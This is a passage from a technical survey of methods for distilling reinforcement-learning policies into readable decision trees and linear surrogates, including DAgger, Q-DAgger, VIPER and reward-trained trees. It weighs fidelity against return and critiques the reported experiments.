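The figures are percentages of the teacher's return. For the DQN teacher, the tree agreed on 78.0% of states and the logistic regression on 73.0%, yet the logistic regression earned more than four times the tree's return. Qian and colleagues attribute linear regression's collapse to errors that accumulate over an episode until the craft crashes.

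The percentages can be misleading because a landing can have a negative score and a ratio becomes extreme when the teacher's score is close to zero. For instance, if the DQN teacher earned 30 points, the tree earned about 14, the logistic regression 60 and the linear regression −441. Qian and colleagues describe this teacher as one of the weaker agents, so the logistic regression may not have needed much skill to double its return.

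Surrogates also outscored their teacher in RoadRunner, where the tree earned 102.7% of the PPO network's return and the logistic regression earned 107.0%. Leads this small may be due to chance. A real lead would show that the teacher makes mistakes and that the surrogate does not repeat all of them, because no policy can beat an optimal teacher. Such a result is good for someone who wants to replace the network, but Bewley calls it actively bad for someone who wants to understand the network, since the surrogate may hide limitations that an explanation should reveal.

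The two papers share two authors, the Atari games, the training algorithms and much of their text, but their experiments use different fitting data and their A2C teachers behave differently. In the earlier paper, the trees copied from A2C have several leaves, and the RoadRunner tree slightly outscores its teacher. In ReShap, the A2C networks choose a single action throughout both Atari games, so each tree has only one leaf and trivially matches its teacher. Qian and colleagues rightly discard these results as uninformative. The two papers are not independent confirmation of each other, and the later figures do not come from rerunning the earlier experiments.

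Their studies of human readers also overlap, which is more troublesome. In both studies, people traced a Ms. Pac-Man tree by hand to find its action, with 30 participants in the earlier study and 50 in ReShap's. ReShap's questions list values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, which fit the tree in the earlier paper. The tree printed in ReShap first tests feature 13, for which the questions give no value. The participants' answers therefore seem to concern the earlier tree, and are not evidence that people can follow the new one.

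### Explaining the teacher or replacing it

ReShap concludes from the LunarLander results that return should be the primary measure and fidelity a secondary check. This suits a surrogate that will replace the network. But the paper's stated purpose is also to help people understand the network's decisions, and a surrogate that agrees with the network on 73% of states and earns twice its return is a poor guide to those decisions.

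Bewley argues, following Zhou, that there is no coherent compromise between replacing a network with a readable tree and explaining the network. Researchers who want a replacement should not value fidelity for its own sake. They can use the network to help train the tree, then discard the network once the tree performs well enough. Those who want an explanation should treat the tree as a scientific instrument, make its uncertainties explicit, and never put it in control. Bewley compares running such a tree as a policy to fielding sports-analytics software in a football match.

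Others have tried to achieve both fidelity and high return. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, share Bewley's worry that methods such as VIPER, which Bastani and colleagues used to train their trees, favour return over fidelity. They therefore subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the surrogate and teacher differ. In three-against-three battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, their trees agreed with the teacher 89.3% of the time and won 87.7% of battles, compared with 66.0% and 77.8% for VIPER.

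With eight units on each side, agreement hardly changed from one surrogate to another, but the win rate did.

| Surrogate in the eight-unit battle | Agreement with teacher | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| Tree trained with VIPER | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| Tree trained with DAgger | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Tree trained with the fidelity penalty | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| Nearest-neighbour model with the penalty | 77.4% | 64.3% |
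| Support vector machine with the penalty | 76.9% | 78.8% |

The two surrogates that play best, the nearest-neighbour model and the support vector machine, are also the hardest to interpret. The nearest-neighbour model chooses its action by looking up similar recorded states, and the support vector machine weighs the current state against many recorded ones, so neither can be read as a short list of rules, as a tree can. Liu and colleagues also combine return and agreement into a single average. A surrogate that scores 0.9 on return and 0.5 on agreement then gets the same average as one with the scores reversed, although the first is a candidate for replacing the teacher and the second for explaining it.

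*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a broader case for combining the aims. It reports that compact tree programs matched their teachers on a range of tasks, and that people could read them, edit them to correct unwanted behaviour in Atari games, and use them to explain real farming strategies. This approach is attractive, but an edited tree is a different policy from the network it originally described. The network still has the unwanted behaviour, so anyone who reads the edited tree as a description of the network will wrongly believe that the fault has gone.

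Bewley's rule is both strictest and least needed when a tree chooses the same action as the teacher in every state that either of them reaches. One tree can then serve both purposes, even if it copies the teacher's mistakes. The aims conflict only where the tree has to differ from the teacher, and they conflict most when the teacher also performs poorly or when the tree cannot carry out the teacher's plan.

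The rule also seems too strict in forbidding the running of explanatory trees. The surrogate that missed the bend had 99% fidelity on both sets of states, and measuring its return would have exposed the missing action immediately. A large difference in return can refute an explanation because it proves that the two policies differ somewhere that matters, but a small difference cannot confirm one, as the policies that crash in fog and at roundabouts show. Return is a useful test for an explanatory tree as long as the tree wasn't selected for its return.

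When explaining the teacher conflicts with acting well, an analyst needs two trees. The traveller's teacher chooses the narrow bridge, so a tree that explains the teacher must choose it too. A tree that will guide the traveller, but is too coarse to keep the traveller balanced on the bridge, should choose the road, even though it then agrees with the teacher less often.

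## Training a surrogate on the states it visits and on the errors that matter

To collect the states that the teacher's recordings lack, *DAgger* (short for "dataset aggregation"), Ross and colleagues' algorithm, runs imperfect surrogates during training and labels the states they reach with the teacher's actions. For the cart-pole network, it works as follows:

1. The analyst runs the network for a few episodes and records each state and the network's push.
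2. She fits a tree to the recordings.
3. She puts the tree in control. It lets the pole lean to three degrees, then five, and so visits states that the recordings lacked.
4. She feeds each of these states to the network and records the push it outputs, although the tree's own push is the one that moves the cart.
5. She adds the newly labelled states to all the earlier ones, fits a new tree to the whole collection and returns to step 3.

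After a fixed number of rounds, she keeps whichever tree did best in separate validation runs.

Steps 1 and 2 alone are behaviour cloning. In the two-state version of cart-pole, the tree that always pushes a tilted pole the wrong way matches the teacher on 91% of the states the teacher visits, but the later rounds reveal its mistake. Once the analyst adds the states from that tree's own run, the pole is tilted in about half of the data, so a new tree that repeated the mistake would match the teacher only about half the time.

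The analyst keeps the old data because a tree fitted only to the latest failures could recover a tilted pole but fail to keep an upright one steady. The analyst can also let the teacher control some of the steps in early rounds, since a very bad surrogate mostly visits states that a better one will never reach.

Before DAgger, Ross and Bagnell had proposed two methods that train on the surrogate's own states. Forward training fits a separate policy for every time step, so a 500-step episode would need 500 trees. SMILe builds a mixture of policies and picks one at random at each step. DAgger produces the single deterministic policy that a reader needs.

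### The guarantee and its conditions

Let ℓᵢ(π) be the share of states visited by the surrogate of round i on which policy π and the teacher choose different actions. Then ℓᵢ(πᵢ) is that surrogate's disagreement rate on its own states, or one minus its surrogate-state fidelity. Let ε_N be the lowest average disagreement that any single permitted policy achieves over the states from all N rounds. With the teacher in control only in the first round, Ross and colleagues' argument comes down to two inequalities:

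$$\min_i\, \ell_i(\pi_i) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i) \;\le\; \varepsilon_N + \gamma_N$$

The first holds because the best surrogate is at least as good as the average one. In the second, γ_N is the *average regret*, a bound on how much worse the successive surrogates did than the best fixed policy would have done on the same states. A fitting method has "no regret" if γ_N shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. If ε_N is 2% and γ_N has fallen to 0.5%, at least one surrogate has a surrogate-state fidelity of 97.5% or more.

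Combining this with the recoverability bound gives a limit on the lost return:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; u\,T\,\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

As before, u is the largest drop in performance that one wrong action can cause if the teacher then takes over. The number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to uT if the learner can run unlimited episodes in each round. If the number of episodes per round is fixed, the proof requires a number of rounds proportional to u²T².

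The guarantee holds only if the teacher can label any state the surrogate reaches. A network can do this in milliseconds. A human driver would have to name the right steering angle while someone else steers, and a file of past prescriptions cannot supply new labels. The method also requires somewhere bad surrogates can safely take control, which for cars and patients means a simulator.

The guarantee does not ensure that ε_N is small. If the permitted trees are too coarse to copy the teacher, ε_N includes their misspecification error. ε_N also includes error on the states that the earliest and worst surrogates visited, so a small tree may have to use some of its few tests on situations that the final tree would never reach.

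The last condition concerns the fitting method. Refitting to all the data so far has no regret if the loss is strongly convex in the surrogate's parameters (it curves upwards like a bowl), because new data then move the best fit less and less. Decision trees do not meet this strong convexity requirement.

### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game with a track that floats in space. The teacher was a person, and the surrogate was a linear rule that computed the steering from the game image, shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Training clones on more of the teacher's laps did not make them fall off the track less often, because the laps were nearly identical and contained almost no examples of recovering from mistakes. The surrogate trained with SMILe still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds of one lap each, while the one trained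 with DAgger had stopped falling after 15 rounds.

In a version of Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that could simulate the consequences of its actions. It always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the clone had no examples of standing right next to one and often got stuck there. DAgger's surrogates met that situation during training and learned to get out of it. They travelled about 3,000 units on stages that averaged 4,200 to 4,300 units in length. Letting the teacher control some of the steps, with its share halving each round, made little difference (3,030 units with this change and 2,980 without).

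The gain was smaller when the feedback was weak. In a handwriting task, the model read a word one character at a time, using its previous guess as an input. Reading each character separately gave 82% accuracy. Adding the previous character as an input gave 83.6% when training always supplied the correct one, and DAgger gave 85.5%.

All of these surrogates were linear, so the experiments show that the method can work with a restricted model class. But the surrogates were not readable; the one for Mario, for example, had 27,152 inputs.

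### When the fewest disagreements give the worst policy

DAgger gives every disagreement the same weight. Bastani and colleagues constructed a process in which this selects the wrong policy. In a version with k = 9 and α = 0.5, an agent starts on square 0 of a corridor with 19 squares, numbered −9 to 9, and has 30 steps available. A hatch on square −8 leads down to a prize of 30, and square 9 holds a prize of 29.5. The episode ends when the agent collects either prize, walks off square −9 or tries an action that its square does not allow, such as going down where there is no hatch.

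The teacher walks left to square −8, goes down and earns 30. Suppose the surrogate has to be a tree with a single leaf, so it can only go left or right, and must make the same choice on every square.

| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Squares on which it acts | 0 to −9 | 0 to 9 |
| Disagreements with the teacher | 1 of 10 (it walks past the hatch) | 9 of 10 |
| Surrogate-state fidelity | 90% | 10% |
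| Return | 0 | 29.5 |

DAgger would choose the surrogate that nearly always agrees with the teacher, even though that surrogate earns no reward and the one that nearly always disagrees earns almost all of it. More rounds would not help, because the teacher's label is "left" on almost every square that either surrogate visits.

The teacher's Q-values contain the missing information. For a surrogate π, Bastani and colleagues define the loss in a state as

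$$\ell(s,\pi) = V^{\pi^*}(s) - Q^{\pi^*}(s,\pi(s))$$

which is the return lost by taking the surrogate's action once and then giving control back to the teacher. Walking right from square 0 costs nothing by this measure, since the teacher would turn round and still reach the hatch in time. The same is true on every square up to 7. On square 8, walking right ends the episode with 29.5 instead of 30, a loss of 0.5. Walking left past the hatch loses all 30. These totals, 0.5 and 30, are exactly the gaps between the teacher's return and the two surrogates' returns. Bastani and colleagues prove that this always holds if one adds up the losses over the states the surrogate itself visits.

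### The Q-DAgger weight

This loss is awkward to train on because it depends on which wrong action the surrogate chooses. Bastani and colleagues therefore replace that action with the worst one available. The loss is zero when the surrogate agrees with the teacher, and otherwise it cannot exceed the cost of the worst action, so

$$\ell(s,\pi) \;\le\; w(s)\,\mathbf{1}[\pi(s)\neq\pi^*(s)], \qquad w(s) = V^{\pi^*}(s) - \min_a Q^{\pi^*}(s,a)$$

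The weight w(s) depends only on the teacher, so the analyst can compute it once for each state. *Q-DAgger* is DAgger with every disagreement multiplied by this weight.

In cart-pole with 100 steps left, a pole leaning close to the limit has a weight of about 98, and an upright, still pole has a weight of zero. If 950 of 1,000 recorded states have a weight of 1 and the other 50, the critical ones, have a weight of 95, the critical states make up 5% of the data but 83% of the total weight. A small tree therefore gains most by using its few tests on them.

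The bound on the lost return becomes Tε_N + O(1), where ε_N is now the weighted loss. The weights in ε_N account for the harm done by mistakes, which the factor u did before. DAgger's bound weights every disagreement by the return lost to the worst mistake in any state, while the new bound uses the worst mistake in the state where the disagreement occurs. The guarantee is therefore much better for a surrogate that errs only in states where even the worst mistake loses little return.

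With two actions, as in cart-pole, the worst-case weight equals the actual loss from a mistake, because there is only one wrong action. With three or more, the weight can be much larger than the loss from the action the surrogate takes, as in Bastani and colleagues' example. An agent on square 0 can go down, which ends the episode with nothing, so square 0 has a weight of 30. So does every other square on which either surrogate disagrees with the teacher. The weighted loss is then 30 for "always left" and 270 for "always right", so Q-DAgger makes the same wrong choice as DAgger. Their theorem about this process ranks the two surrogates by the exact loss, but the algorithm trains on the weighted loss.

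Even the exact loss can favour the worse tree during training, because the training data come from earlier policies. The traveller at the junction loses 38 points by taking the bridge with a coarse tree and 10 by taking the road, and the exact loss gives the same totals when each tree is measured on the states it visits. But the earlier policies all crossed the bridge. On their data, the loss for a tree that takes the road includes both the 10 points at the junction and the tree's errors on the bridge, which it would never cross. The fit therefore keeps choosing the bridge.

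### VIPER line by line

*VIPER* is Bastani and colleagues' version of Q-DAgger for decision trees, designed to produce trees small enough for a computer to check for safety. Lines 2 to 5 repeat for N rounds.

| Line | What happens | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The analyst starts with no data and puts the teacher in control. | The first tree will be a weighted clone. |
| 2 | She runs the current policy for M episodes and labels every visited state with the teacher's action. | From the second round on, the current policy is the latest tree. |
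| 3 | She adds the labelled states to those from earlier rounds. | This is DAgger's aggregation step. |
| 4 | She draws a new dataset from the collection, picking states with probability proportional to w(s). | Critical states appear many times and harmless ones rarely or never. |
| 5 | She fits a tree to the new dataset with CART, a standard algorithm that adds one test at a time. | CART itself needs no changes, because the weights are already in the data. |
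| 6 | After the last round, she keeps the tree that scores best in validation. | A later tree can be worse than an earlier one. |

The theory does not hold at line 5. A small change to a threshold in a tree either leaves every recorded state in the same leaf or moves at least one to another leaf, so the loss changes in steps and is not convex. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that no online learning algorithm offers the regret guarantee that DAgger needs for such a loss, and they use refitting as a heuristic. In the two inequalities above, the best tree still does at least as well as the average one, but nobody has shown that γ_N shrinks. CART adds further error because it chooses one test at a time, which does not generally find the best tree even for a fixed dataset.

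A better algorithm for fitting the surrogate would not be enough to fix this. Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, prove that for any horizon of three or more steps there is a problem on which every learner that must pick its policies from the permitted class has regret that never shrinks. In a small invented example, the teacher goes straight on at a junction, but the only permitted trees are A, which turns left, and B, which turns right. A's next action is wrong on the left-hand road, where B's would be right, and B's is wrong on the right-hand road, where A's would be right. Whichever tree the learner runs, the other would have done better on the data from that round. If the learner alternates between them, its tree is wrong on the chosen road every time, while either tree, kept fixed and scored on the same data, would be wrong there only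 half the time.

Li and Zhang avoid the problem by letting the learner use mixtures of policies. This restores the guarantee, but the surrogate is no longer a single readable tree. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) gives regret guarantees for general policy classes, but it assumes further conditions and a routine that solves the classification problem over the whole class, which CART does not do.

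The missing proof matters less for a surrogate than for a controller that has to learn in the field, because the analyst can run all N trees in the simulator and measure their returns and surrogate-state fidelity. She can then see whether any of the trees is good, although she has no guarantee beforehand that one will be.

### Tree sizes in 2018

Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with DAgger on the Atari game Pong, where the score runs from −21 to 21. The trees received numbers describing the positions and motion of the ball and paddle instead of the screen image. The table gives the smallest tree each method needed to reach a given score.

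| Score | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

Both methods train on states the surrogate visits, so the difference should come from the weighting. Bastani and colleagues suggest this too, saying that VIPER prioritizes accuracy on critical states. But the comparison covers only one game and one teacher. The perfect tree is also far too large to read. Its 769 nodes include 384 tests, about 25 times as many as Craven and Shavlik allowed. On a simulated running robot with continuous actions, a tree needed 9,757 nodes to score 4,014 points, compared with the network's 4,189.

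*Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) later tested how much VIPER's other component, the aggregated data, contributes on Pong. With the tree size capped at 80, a version that kept the weights but collected data only from the teacher scored −7.6, so weighting alone was not enough.

They also object to the aggregated data, because it includes states that only the tree's failed predecessors visited, so the tree's structure partly reflects situations the teacher never meets. VIPER's tree and the tree from their own method, which was trained without aggregation, had similar returns, but VIPER's scored 0.34 and theirs 0.09 on a measure of the distance between the surrogate's states and the teacher's. This hardly matters to an analyst who wants to replace the network, but one who wants to explain its normal behaviour has reason to be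 careful with DAgger's data. The weights raise a similar concern. A state where all actions are equally good has zero weight and drops out of the training set, so the tree's action there is little evidence of the teacher's.

### Forty thousand surrogates

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) report the largest comparison of these methods in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They fitted roughly 40,000 surrogates to publicly available networks: about 35,000 on classic control tasks such as cart-pole, 5,000 on simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics engine, and 400 on Atari games described by the positions of objects. The surrogates were linear rules, ordinary trees, trees with diagonal splits and very small neural networks. One program ran all three training methods, performing behaviour cloning with a single round, DAgger with several,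 and Q-DAgger with the weights switched on.

DAgger's surrogates earned higher returns than behavioral clones on classic control and MuJoCo, and Q-DAgger did best on Atari. The surrogates almost always matched their teachers on the classic tasks, but on MuJoCo and Atari even the best method's surrogates did worse than their teachers on average.

The design supports the first of these results much better than the second, because most of the possible comparisons are missing.

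| | Behaviour cloning | DAgger | Q-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic control | yes | yes | yes, but only with DQN teachers |
| MuJoCo | yes | yes | no |
| Atari | no | yes | yes |

Q-DAgger could not run on MuJoCo because its weight requires a finite list of actions, and these robots have continuous ones. On the classic tasks, cloning and DAgger imitated both PPO and DQN teachers, while Q-DAgger imitated only the DQN teachers because PPO does not compute Q-values. Any difference between DAgger and Q-DAgger on those tasks could therefore come from the teachers. The Atari comparison avoids this problem because both methods had DQN teachers, but it covers only four games and five repetitions.

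Kohler and colleagues' program also returns the surrogate from the last round. DAgger's guarantee applies to the best surrogate from all the rounds, or to one drawn at random from them, and the last one can be worse than either. This may have worsened the results of both iterative methods, which makes DAgger's lead over cloning more convincing.

The averages cover all types of surrogate, so they don't show how well small trees do on their own. Small networks tended to earn the most reward on classic control tasks, while trees tended to do so on Atari games. Some fairly simple surrogates solved Pong, which needs 20 numbers to describe a state, but none reached the target score in Seaquest, which needs 180.

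### Teachers without Q-values

Many modern teachers have no Q-values, only a probability for each action. Bastani and colleagues suggest using the logarithm of that probability as a substitute. This is correct if the teacher's training method makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value, because differences between log-probabilities then equal differences between Q-values. For a PPO teacher, *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026), which translates policies into logic programs, uses a related substitute, the margin between the network's two highest raw action scores.

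For other teachers, these substitutes measure confidence, and a network can be confident about a choice that matters little. Suppose a driving network assigns 99.9% probability to taking the left of two empty lanes, and 60% to braking when a pedestrian may be about to step out. The margin is log(0.999/0.001), or 6.9, for the lane choice and log(0.6/0.4), or 0.4, for braking. Resampling by the margin would give the harmless lane choice 17 times as much weight as the safety-critical decision about the pedestrian.

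*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) extracts rules from teachers with continuous actions, for which a worst Q-value is hard to compute. It keeps DAgger's loop but adds only the states on which the surrogate's action differs markedly from the teacher's. Before the loop starts, it clusters the teacher's states and samples around the cluster centres with a little noise, so that the states the teacher visits most often don't dominate the fit. The paper's tree baseline is VIPER without Q-values, which amounts to DAgger. A score labelled "VIPER" in a recent paper therefore doesn't always measure the effect of the weight that Bastani and colleagues proposed.

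### Scoring every action

VIPER weights each state by its importance but penalizes all wrong actions in that state equally. Li and colleagues changed the tree-fitting algorithm to sum the exact loss of each possible action in each leaf. This would solve the corridor problem, because on the teacher's squares "always right" has a loss of 0 and "always left" has a loss of 30.

On cart-pole, however, the change worked badly for trees that a person could read. The table shows average returns from Li and colleagues' tests. The teacher's return was 200, and all the data came from the teacher's own runs.

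| Maximum tree size | Behaviour cloning | Exact loss | Exact loss plus a penalty for disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175.7 | 17.8 | 175.7 |
| 7 | 167.8 | 112.5 | 194.0 |
| 31 | 190.0 | 199.2 | 194.7 |
| 63 | 190.8 | 171.1 | 186.9 |

Li and colleagues explain that the exact loss ignores the difference between the states the teacher visits and those the surrogate visits, which is large when the tree is small. The Q-values make this worse because they measure the return if the teacher takes over after one mistake, which does not happen when the tree is used. In a well-balanced state, nearly every push then appears to do little harm, so the loss gives the tree little incentive to copy the teacher. Penalising disagreement restores that incentive. Li and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty from five values by looking at the returns, which gives the last column some advantage.

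*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) uses the same two ideas to train linear surrogates. Its algorithm, EXPLAIN, adjusts the surrogate to raise its expected *advantage* (the Q-value of its action minus the value of the state) while keeping its action probabilities close to the teacher's. EXPLAIN trains on a fixed set of teacher recordings and never runs the surrogate during training. However, the recordings must include a Q-value for every action in every state, so a log of what a doctor or driver did would not be enough.

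The method should help most when many actions are equally good. Dispoto and colleagues tested this by giving a pole-balancing task 100 actions whose forces followed a sine wave through two cycles, so most forces appeared several times under different labels. Imitation alone penalizes a clone for choosing a different label with the same force, even though both actions have the same advantage. Adding the advantage raised the average return and made it less variable. In a task where a car climbs a hill using 50 actions, small errors matter less, and imitation alone did just as well.

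A theorem motivates the objective, but its bound is too loose to be useful unless the surrogate is almost identical to the teacher in every state. The term for the difference between the two policies has the coefficient γ/(2(1 − γ)³), which is 495,000 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. With that discount factor and rewards of at most 1, the largest possible return is only 100.

The most readable result came from a trading agent. The linear surrogate reduced the agent's policy to roughly one rule: buy when the best bid is for more units than the best offer, and sell when it is for fewer. The rule made money in a simulation without transaction costs.

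### Bounds that depend on tree size

Chen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *RGMDT*, start from the number of leaves that a reader can tolerate. Each leaf assigns one action to a group of states, so they try to group states in which the teacher's Q-values follow a similar pattern. They measure similarity by the angle between the lists of Q-values. Two cart-pole states with Q-values of (100, 2) and (50, 1) for the two pushes point in the same direction and belong together. A state with (2, 100) points in a very different one. For a single agent, their bound is

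$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \;\le\; O\!\left(Q_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{c}{\log_2(L+1)-1}}\right)$$

where L is the number of leaves, c is the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle) between each state's Q-values and the centre of its group, and Q_max is the greatest length of any such list.

A bound in terms of L is attractive for readable surrogates, but this one is hard to rely on because the theorem divides by the logarithm of the number of leaves, whereas Chen and colleagues multiply by it when they discuss their results. The grouping can also waste leaves. The Q-value vectors for an upright pole, (100, 100), and a leaning one, (100, 2), are about 44 degrees apart, so the method tends to separate the two states, although the first push is ideal for both.

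On a simulated hopping robot, their trees clearly beat ordinary CART trees when data were scarce. With 80,000 samples and 64 nodes, they averaged 777 points against 449 for CART. With 800,000 samples, the two scored about the same (459 and 461), so their advantage seems to be that they need less data. The test did not include VIPER, and each split was a diagonal boundary over all the inputs, which is harder to read than a threshold on one input.

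### Several agents at once

Another problem arises when several agents act together and the analyst replaces all of them with trees. In *MAVIPER*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) first tried training each tree with VIPER while the original networks controlled the other agents, a version they call IVIPER. Each tree then learns to cooperate with skilled teammates, but in use its teammates are other small trees.

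MAVIPER trains the trees together, and all of them are in control when the analyst collects data. A state's weight for one agent is the value that agent would lose by taking its worst action, averaged over what the others might do. The algorithm grows the trees in turn, one level at a time. Before adding a test, it predicts how the other agents' finished trees will act and discards states in which too few of them would act correctly, since one agent's good action achieves little there.

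In one test, two defenders had to cover two targets against an adversary that did not know which one was real. With trees of at most four levels, IVIPER's defenders succeeded in 33% of episodes against a range of opponents, and MAVIPER's succeeded in 77%. MAVIPER did better because its two defenders' trees mostly tested their positions relative to different targets, so the defenders split up. IVIPER's defenders both attended mainly to the real target, which left the other uncovered and made it easier for the adversary to guess which was real.

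## Training a readable policy directly on reward

All the methods so far train a tree to copy a teacher. An analyst who only wants to replace the teacher can instead look for the tree with the highest return. A tree that keeps falling off the narrow bridge then scores badly, even if it follows the teacher's route closely. But the learner now has to find a good tree from reward alone.

### An arbitrary choice that imitation copies

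In *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, Kohler and colleagues motivate this approach with a grid of four squares. The agent starts on a random square and can move up, down, left or right. The bottom-right square is the goal, where any action earns one point and leaves the agent in place. Actions in the other squares earn nothing. A tree with one test solves the task by moving the agent right from the left column and down from the right column.

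All four actions are equally good in the goal, so an optimal teacher may choose any of them there. Suppose it goes left. The teacher then uses three different actions. A tree with one test has only two leaves, with one action each, so it cannot copy the teacher exactly. The table compares two such trees over episodes of 100 steps.

| | Teacher | Best tree | Tree that copies the goal action |
|---|---|---|---|
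| Top left | right | right | right |
| Top right | down | down | left |
| Bottom left | right | right | right |
| Bottom right (goal) | left | down | left |
| Teacher-state fidelity | 100% | 1% | 99.5% |
| Average return | 99 | 99 | 50 |

The teacher spends nearly all its time in the goal, where its action doesn't matter, so an imitator learns mainly to copy that action. The resulting tree moves back and forth along the top row forever if it starts there. Adding the states the tree itself visits to the training data, as DAgger does, may not help, because this tree also spends about twice as many steps in the goal as in the top-right square.

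Kohler and colleagues trained teachers with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates Q-values from experience and picks the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning found an optimal policy in all 100 runs. When the teacher broke ties by the order in which the actions were listed, it usually went left in the goal, and DAgger and VIPER found an optimal tree less often than when the teacher broke ties at random. With random tie-breaking, VIPER almost always found an optimal tree.

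VIPER should not have had this problem with exact Q-values, because it would have given the goal zero weight. Its estimates were probably slightly off. A wrong move in the top-right square loses only about 2 points if the teacher then takes over, so small errors in the Q-values for the goal could outweigh that loss. The example shows that imitation can miss the best tree, and that a small change to the teacher can largely fix this.

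### Questions as actions

To learn a tree from reward, an agent must build the tree as part of its task. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) makes each question about a feature an action the agent can take. The agent keeps a lower and an upper bound for every feature, and a question such as "is x at most 1?" narrows the bounds on x. An ordinary action changes the real state and resets the bounds.

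On the grid, with x and y both running from 0 to 2, an agent that starts at the top left might proceed as follows:

1. It knows only that x and y are each between 0 and 2. It asks whether x is at most 1.
2. The answer is yes, so x is now between 0 and 1. The agent moves right, and the bounds reset.
3. It asks the same question again. The answer is no, so x is between 1 and 2, and the agent moves down into the goal.

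Each question corresponds to a test in a tree and each move to a leaf, so one can read the optimal tree from this behaviour. The reward for asking a question, ζ, controls the size of the tree, since a more negative ζ favours fewer questions.

This works only if the policy chooses its actions from the bounds alone. An agent that could also see its true position would have no reason to ask anything, and its behaviour would not correspond to a tree. Kohler and colleagues point out that learning a tree this way therefore means solving a *partially observable* MDP, in which the agent receives only an observation that may be the same in several states. The policy must also be deterministic and *memoryless*, choosing its action from the current observation alone.

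Finding the best policy of this kind is NP-hard in general, even with full knowledge of the dynamics, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. There is also a more specific difficulty. Right after a reset, all four squares look the same to the agent, so the value of that observation o is an average over the states s it might be in:

$$V^{\pi}(o)=\sum_{s}P^{\pi}(s\mid o)\,V^{\pi}(s,o)$$

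The probabilities depend on the policy π. If the agent changes what it does after one answer, it will reach different squares, and the values of its other observations will change too. The feedback that makes a surrogate's inputs depend on its own actions therefore also affects the learning algorithm.

### What the algorithms found

Kohler and colleagues first ran several standard algorithms on the grid with 100 different values of ζ between 0 and 1, a range in which the one-test tree is the best deterministic policy. They repeated each run 100 times. None of the algorithms found that tree often. The most common result was a tree with no test, which repeats a single move forever.

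They then fixed ζ at 0.5 and tried a wide range of learning rates and other settings, with ten runs of a million steps for each. Q-learning found the optimal tree in about 3% of runs. When given the full state, it found the optimal policy in about 50% of runs, both on the plain grid and on the version with questions.

Both figures are averages over all the settings, including bad ones. With their best settings, two specialised algorithms found the optimal tree in all ten runs. These algorithms use the true position during training to estimate values, but the policy they produce sees only the bounds. The tree is therefore learnable, but finding good settings took a lot of computation. One of the algorithms had 768 combinations of settings to try on a four-square grid, ten times each, so the search took 7,680 runs of a million steps.

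The scoring may have made the task harder than necessary. Topin and colleagues use a separate discount factor, close to 1, for questions, so that asking hardly reduces later rewards. Kohler and colleagues discount questions like any other step, and an agent in the goal misses out on a point whenever it asks a question. They therefore have to reward the agent for asking. With ζ = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99, the one-test tree is worth about 74, while always going right is worth about 50. Choosing randomly between right and down is worth about 98, because it reaches the goal without any questions. An algorithm that learns random policies would therefore be correct to choose this one, even though it is useless as a readable rule.

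Cart-pole does not have this problem, because Kohler and colleagues did not discount rewards there. Topin and colleagues had reported that their method and imitation produced similar trees on this task. Kohler and colleagues reran the comparison with trees of at most two levels and a maximum return of 200. The best version of Topin and colleagues' method averaged 139 over 20 runs. Its best single tree scored about 175, but its most common one scored 12 because it repeated one action. A typical imitated tree scored 185, and the best one scored 200. The rerun may not match the original exactly, because Topin and colleagues had not published all their settings, but Kohler and colleagues tried several options for the missing ones.

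### Removing the effect of actions

In the experiment most relevant to surrogates, Kohler and colleagues turned the grid into a classification task. Each square is a data point with one of two labels, and the agent earns a point for assigning the correct one. The next square is then drawn at random instead of depending on the agent's action. The agent still cannot see which square it is on and has to ask about x or y.

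The same standard algorithms now consistently found the optimal one-test tree, because P(s | o) no longer depends on the policy. If the agent has observed that x is at most 1, it is equally likely to be on either of the two squares in that column, whatever it did before. The bounds then work as the full state of an ordinary MDP, so Q-learning can use them reliably.

Kohler and colleagues conclude that partial observability is the main obstacle. More precisely, the obstacle is hidden information combined with actions that affect later states. The algorithms perform adequately on the classification task, which also hides the square but where actions don't affect later states. Q-learning also does much better on the plain grid, where actions affect later states but nothing is hidden. It nearly always fails only when the task combines hidden information with such actions.

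The experiments use small tasks, each with four states and solvable with a single test. The classification task also differs in having fewer actions and an immediate reward for every label. The experiments therefore do not show how much of the difficulty would remain with other scoring rules, or how it grows with the size of the task. They also cover only one way of learning a tree.

*Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) starts with a small decision tree and adds a test only when this would raise the policy's estimated return by enough. The method can never revise a test after adding it, as Vos and Verwer (2024) point out in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, so an early mistake is hard to undo.

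### Trees trained by policy gradient

Other methods fix the shape of the tree in advance and learn the tests at its nodes and the actions at its leaves. They use *policy gradient* algorithms such as PPO, which run a policy, estimate which actions did better than expected, and adjust the policy's parameters to make those actions more likely. An ordinary tree does not suit these algorithms because moving a threshold changes its actions abruptly.

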